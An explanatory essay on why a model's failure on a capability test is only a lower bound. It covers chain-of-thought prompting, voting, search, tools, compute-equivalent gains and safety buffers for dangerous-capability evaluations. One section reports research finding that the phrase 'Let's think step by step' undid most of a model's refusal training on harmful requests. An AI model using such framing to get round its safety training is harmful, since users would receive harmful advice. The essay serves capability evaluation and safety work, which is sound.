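Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, argue that methods like tree of thoughts, which call the model at every step of the search, are inefficient and neither sound (every answer returned is correct) nor complete (a solution is found whenever one exists). They instead have the model write code that generates the possible steps from a given state and code that checks whether a state is a solution. An ordinary search program then uses this code without calling the model again. The original version needed a person to help get the code right. Cao, Katz and colleagues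 (2025), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person with automatic tests of the code and report 100% accuracy on every problem type they tried, with models of various sizes.

This method is clearly better for puzzles with exact rules. It doesn't help with the writing task, because nobody can write a program that recognises a good passage. It also measures a different skill, which is whether the model can describe a problem in code.

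### Models trained to reason

Newer models with a reasoning mode do some of their searching inside the chain of thought. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined reasoning traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In its trace, o1 abruptly dropped one approach and returned to an earlier point, much as a depth-first search does. DeepSeek-R1 spent more of its text checking its own work. Gemini made a mistake while checking and went back to the beginning. The paper covers only a handful of traces, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often, or how much it contributes to correct answers.

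Published scores for these models on the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from other mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own report, states that a majority vote over many answers from a model without this training still scores lower than a reasoning model, even when both generate the same total number of tokens. In that comparison, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, solved 24.7% of the problems and averaged 711 tokens per answer, about a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's average.

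The outer methods can still help, though. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes got stuck on a wrong path, and a majority vote over its answers raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%.

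## What the case shows about claims that a model lacks a capability

Chain-of-thought prompting, voting and tree search all raised scores without changing the model's parameters. The earlier, lower scores therefore measured the model together with one way of using it. Wei and colleagues made the general point that "standard prompting only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". If so, failing a test is not enough to show that a model lacks the skill.

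### Why a low score is a lower bound

A tester tries some ways of getting answers from a model and reports the best score. Nobody can try every way, and trying another can raise the best score but never lower it. Kojima and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 93.0% by changing only the prompt.

Scores can also be too high. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data, and a scoring program once marked "A, B, C, D, or E" as correct. A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the tester has dealt with problems like these.

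In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, written for readers outside the field, Bowman (2023) argues that a laboratory that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can forecast how well the model will predict text but not which skills it will gain. One of his examples is that GPT-3 does better when it writes out its reasoning, which he says people discovered only several months after the model was broadly deployed.

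"Several months" is right if the count starts in November 2021, when OpenAI dropped its waiting list. Counting from the opening of the API in June 2020, the first systematic tests on word problems took about a year and a half, though some players found the technique within weeks. A developer who relied on research papers to learn what GPT-3 could do would have learned of it well after a few people on a games forum did.

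Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that because people can type anything into a language model, some of its skills may stay unknown until somebody happens to type the text that brings them out. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, whose players could steer the game to any topic and so in effect had general access to GPT-3.

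The team also tested an ability nobody had built on purpose. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether they would reoffend, a use of language models the team opposes. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the descriptions included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

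An accuracy of 63% shows little skill, and Ganguli and colleagues call the models unreliable predictors. But the problem here also differs from the one with GPT-3's arithmetic, which researchers tested and underestimated. A developer would probably never have thought to test whether a model could predict reoffending. Better prompts help when a test underestimates a model, but not when nobody thinks to run the test.

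### Gains measured in training compute

To decide how far a low score might be from the truth, a developer needs some idea of how much later techniques could add. Percentage points are awkward for this, because ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten on another. Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They call it the compute-equivalent gain, and it comes from four steps:

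1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score p* with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues used scores from published papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often find only a minimum for the gain. If a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

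Wei and colleagues found that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 9.6% on GSM8K with standard prompting and 29.9% with eight worked examples, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% with standard prompting. Google had trained both models on the same 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. On this benchmark, the worked examples therefore gave the smaller model a gain equivalent to a ninefold or greater increase in training compute.

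Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting raised scores more than the ninefold increase did on only three of the ten arithmetic and common-sense tests that Wei and colleagues ran on PaLM. The last column of the table is a rough estimate that assumes scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between the two sizes.

| Test | 62B, standard | 62B, with steps | 540B, standard | Compute-equivalent gain |
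|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6% | 29.9% | 17.9% | above 9 |
| MAWPS | 61.8% | 80.3% | 79.2% | above 9 |
| Sports Understanding | 72.1% | 93.6% | 80.5% | above 9 |
| Date Understanding | 29.8% | 44.7% | 49.0% | about 5 |
| StrategyQA | 58.4% | 63.4% | 68.6% | about 3 |
| SayCan | 65.8% | 70.0% | 80.8% | about 2 |
| ASDiv | 58.7% | 61.9% | 72.1% | about 2 |
| CSQA | 65.4% | 68.1% | 78.1% | about 2 |
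| SVAMP | 48.2% | 46.7% | 69.4% | none, the score fell |
| AQuA | 25.6% | 22.4% | 25.2% | none, the score fell |

The middle of this range is between 2 and 3. The summary table of Davidson and colleagues gives "> 9 on many benchmarks", which is true of the tests where steps helped most but is not much of a guide to a typical test. Their method also tends to produce high figures, because they generally kept the highest gain among the comparisons available for each benchmark.

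They checked their estimate in an appendix with newer models, using published scores on eight tests. At 52 billion parameters, the gain from writing steps was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them, including MMLU and two sets of science questions. The calculation failed on the eighth, AQuA, because the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smaller one when neither wrote steps. Writing steps still raised the larger model's AQuA score by more than ten points.

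Davidson and colleagues offer two reasons for the smaller gains. Most of these tests involve little mathematics or formal logic, and the newer models were probably better trained for their size. The largest PaLM was trained on too little text to make full use of its 540 billion parameters. Its score without reasoning steps was therefore lower than a model with a better balance of size and training text would have reached with the same compute, which makes the gain from the steps look larger.

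### How uncertain the estimates are

The estimated gain on GSM8K depends heavily on the method of calculation, even with the same six PaLM scores. The direct comparison shows a gain equivalent to at least 9 times the compute. If the score without steps kept rising with the logarithm of compute at the rate seen between 62 and 540 billion parameters, a model would need about 200 times the compute of PaLM 62B to match the 29.9% that PaLM 62B scores with steps. That estimate is probably too high, because the curve was already bending upwards.

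Another way to measure the gain is to find the smallest model that, with steps, matches PaLM 540B without them. Interpolating between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models gives roughly 24 billion parameters, a gain of more than 20. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two definitions disagree whenever a technique works better at some sizes than at others, as chain-of-thought prompting does. For the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the gain on GSM8K was below 1 because writing out the steps lowered its score.

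A large gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test. On the last-letter test, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored at least 18% when prompted with steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without them. The gain is therefore equivalent to more than 67 times the training compute, mostly because standard prompting failed at every size. The worked examples also supplied the whole procedure, so this figure doesn't measure how much ability was hidden in the small model.

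The estimates for voting and search are even weaker. Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain for tree of thoughts, though they expected it to use over 100 times the compute of a single step-by-step answer. For voting, they had figures only for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on scientific papers.

| Test | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning and voting |
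|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics questions | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses, university science problems | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

The last row can't be taken literally, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They come from extending a straight line far beyond any tested model. The small change on GSM8K is also hard to reconcile with the nearly 18 points that voting added to the original PaLM's score on the same test.

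The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues gives a firmer estimate of the gain, more than 26, since a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter one without it. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, allows another fairly direct comparison. A 300-million-parameter version given a million attempts per problem solved more problems than a 9-billion-parameter version given a thousand. Davidson and colleagues put that gain at more than 100.

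Combining techniques makes prediction even harder. Multiplying their separate gains would quickly give absurdly large totals. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, but they found few studies that measured techniques both separately and in combination.

### Setting a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers treat a measured capability as a lower bound and add a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous. The PaLM scores show how hard it is to choose the size of that buffer.

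Suppose a developer had decided that a model able to solve 20% of GSM8K was too dangerous to release. PaLM 62B scored 9.6% with standard prompting. To allow for later techniques worth a ninefold increase in compute, a cautious developer might have checked the score of the model nine times larger, which was 17.9%. The 62B model would have passed even with that margin, but chain-of-thought prompting then raised its score to 29.9%.

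The same margin would have been far too big on SVAMP. It would have implied that PaLM 62B might score 69.4%, when it scored 48.2% without reasoning steps and 46.7% with them. No single multiple suits both tests. A margin based on the GPT-3 and PaLM results would have to be large for tasks with long chains of dependent steps and could be small for tasks that mostly need recall. Real projects usually need both reasoning and recall, and a developer can't always tell beforehand which one limits the model.

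People are also not very good at guessing how far scores will rise. Bowman describes a forecasting competition from the summer of 2021 in which professional forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores language models would reach on two tests in each of the next four years. A year later, scores were well above the forecast for 2024. Some of that progress came from new models, so the competition doesn't measure the effect of prompting alone. Still, a margin set by expert judgement in 2021 would probably have been too small.

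Davidson and colleagues suggest building the buffer into the pass mark, citing Anthropic's 2023 safety policy as an example. The policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these numbers illustrate the method but may no longer apply.

Testing against a low pass mark takes many attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a tester needs 29 attempts at the task to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A pass mark of 10% also doesn't help if the prompt is the problem. PaLM scored zero on the four-name version of the last-letter test with standard prompting, and more attempts with that prompt would probably not have changed much.

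The buffer can be smaller if the developer keeps control of the model. Davidson and colleagues write that developers who monitor how people use a model can react when somebody finds a way to improve a dangerous skill, for example by restricting access. A company that runs the model behind an API can do this, but one that publishes the parameters has to allow for every technique people will find for as long as they keep copies.

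Cost also affects who might make these improvements. Estimates put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at between 30 and 90 million dollars. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and writing eight examples takes only time. Rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover most of these techniques, and Davidson and colleagues propose extending such rules to what happens after training.

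### Step-by-step prompting and harmful answers

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, found a direct link between the phrase "Let's think step by step" and harmful output. They tested three GPT-3 models on 200 questions that asked for help with harmful behaviour, putting each question to the model directly and again with the phrase added. They sampled five answers each time and judged by hand whether each answer encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The table shows the share of answers that discouraged it.

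| Model | Asked directly | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the phrase made models encourage harmful behaviour 19.4 percentage points more often, averaged across three models. Nearly all of the increase comes from text-davinci-003. The two older models encouraged the behaviour in more than 80% of their answers with or without the phrase, so it had little room to increase their rates.

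According to Shaikh and colleagues, the newest model differed from text-davinci-002 only in its improved reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to bring the model closer to what people prefer. That training apparently raised the share of discouraging answers from 19% to 78%, but adding five words that prompted the model to reason undid about nine-tenths of the improvement. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that such prompts bypass the training, though they say the exact mechanism is hard to identify.

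They also used three collections of questions about stereotypes, where the right answer was always some version of "unknown". One question asked which of two sentences was more accurate, one saying that a helpful elderly clerk found an item quickly and the other saying the same of a helpful teenage clerk. Asked directly, the model said it could not answer. With the phrase, it picked the elderly clerk because, it said, that sentence gave more specific information. That reason is wrong, since the sentences differ only in the clerk's age.

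Across these collections, biased answers rose by 8.8 points on average, but the results varied widely. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the collections, the phrase lowered text-davinci-002's share of unbiased answers by about 24 points with either of two prompt formats, but raised text-davinci-003's by 2 to 4 points. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following reduces the harm from writing out steps. That fits the CrowS-Pairs results but not those on the harmful questions, where the best-trained model's answers worsened the most.

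The study measured what the models would write, not whether the harmful advice would have worked, so it is not evidence that the phrase uncovered a dangerous skill. It is relevant to the related argument that a model is safe because it refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates also depend on the prompt, and the 78% rate from direct questions greatly overstated how reliably text-davinci-003 refuses.

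### Objections to the lesson

The large gains were mostly on mathematics and symbolic tasks, so the case supports less than people sometimes claim. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 14 models. If a dangerous task depends mainly on an obscure fact, writing out steps will not supply that fact to a model that lacks it, and an early test that found the model couldn't do the task might have been about right.

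Grade-school math problems are a poor substitute for dangerous capabilities. They are short, have a single correct answer, and come in sets of a thousand with an automatic scorer, so researchers could easily discover that one prompt beat another. A dangerous project may need physical equipment, money, patience and practical experience that no prompt supplies. Researchers therefore can't use the history of GSM8K to estimate how likely a given model is to have a hidden dangerous skill. But in chemistry, as in arithmetic, a model's failure at a task doesn't prove that it lacks the capability.

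A more damaging objection is that the model changed. The team that tried examples with invalid reasoning found in preliminary tests that the original GPT-3 gained little from chain-of-thought prompting, so someone who said in 2020 that GPT-3 was bad at multi-step word problems may have been roughly right about the model available then. Much of the later ability may have come from OpenAI's further training. If so, this is only partly an example of a hidden capability.

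This weakens the claim that the 2020 model already had the full skill, but it does little to support the inability argument. Further training takes little compute compared with the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's instruction training for InstructGPT took about 0.3% of the compute used to train GPT-3. If a later owner or customer can add a skill with so little compute, a safety claim based on the model's current weakness doesn't protect anyone for long. The claim has to cover what the model could do after any such low-compute training.

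Failures differ in how strongly they suggest that a model lacks a skill. There is always another prompt to try, so no failure is proof, but a failure that persists across several quite different methods is much better evidence than a failure with one. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 failed nearly all the GSM8K problems with and without worked steps, and five small open models scored at most 4% on MultiArith with or without "Let's think step by step". Because repeated failures can provide this stronger evidence, the lower-bound argument doesn't make tests uninformative or mean that developers could release nothing.

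### Models that already write out their steps

The gap that people found in GPT-3 is much smaller for newer models. Those with a reasoning mode write out their steps without being asked, so prompting them to do so adds little. Cheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether an instruction to reason step by step still helps the stronger Qwen2.5 models, because every prompt in it included one.

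A tester can still accidentally recreate the test conditions of 2020 by limiting a model to a short answer or switching off its reasoning mode to save money. Either choice removes the space the model would have used for intermediate results. Kojima and colleagues' limit of 128 tokens caused text-davinci-002 to miss at least one easy problem, and a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens for a hard one.

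Other techniques now play the role that chain-of-thought prompting once did. Taking the most common of many sampled answers raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, from 71.0% to 86.7% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, even though the model already wrote long solutions. Tools can help more. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that Meta's researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to using more than 20 times the training compute. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although it could use a translation system.

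The compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture everything added by scaffolding, which is software that runs a model repeatedly and lets it act on the results. LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions, tests its own code and reflects on past failures, raised GPT-3.5's score on a programming test above that of GPT-4 prompted with ordinary examples. That corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10, and it took about 80 times the computation per problem. But a model without scaffolding can't run code or browse the web, however much compute is used to train it, so for many tasks there is no baseline for calculating the gain.

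A tester who gave a current model the best possible prompt but no tools could therefore make the same kind of mistake as a tester in 2020 who asked GPT-3 for only the answer.

### What a failed test has to include

Davidson and colleagues ask testers to use the best available techniques when they check a model for dangerous capabilities, which means testing it with the prompts, tools and scaffolds that a capable user would have. The GPT-3 results help specify what testers should report when they claim that a model lacks a capability.

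A claim that a model lacks a capability should name the exact version of the model, because most people called both davinci and text-davinci-002 "GPT-3" although OpenAI had trained the second one further. Researchers should also test the largest version they intend to make a claim about. Ganguli and colleagues note that many of the most surprising capabilities appear only at large scale, and a pilot on the smaller GPT-3 models would have suggested that writing out steps hurts performance.

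A report that a model lacks a capability should list the methods testers tried and the score for each. If the tenth method added as much as the second, there is probably more to find, but a long run of methods with no improvement makes a large hidden gain less likely. The report should also state the number of attempts per task, the limit on answer length, and whether the scorer would recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. Text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% on StrategyQA, far below guessing, probably because of this kind of scoring failure.

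Testers should also try fine-tuning on the task if a user could do the same, especially when the model's parameters are public. The fine-tuned GPT-3 of Cobbe and colleagues scored 33% on GSM8K in 2021, when a published evaluation with standard prompting would have put a model of that size at around 15%. Prompted models passed 33% within months, so fine-tuning can also underestimate what a model can do.
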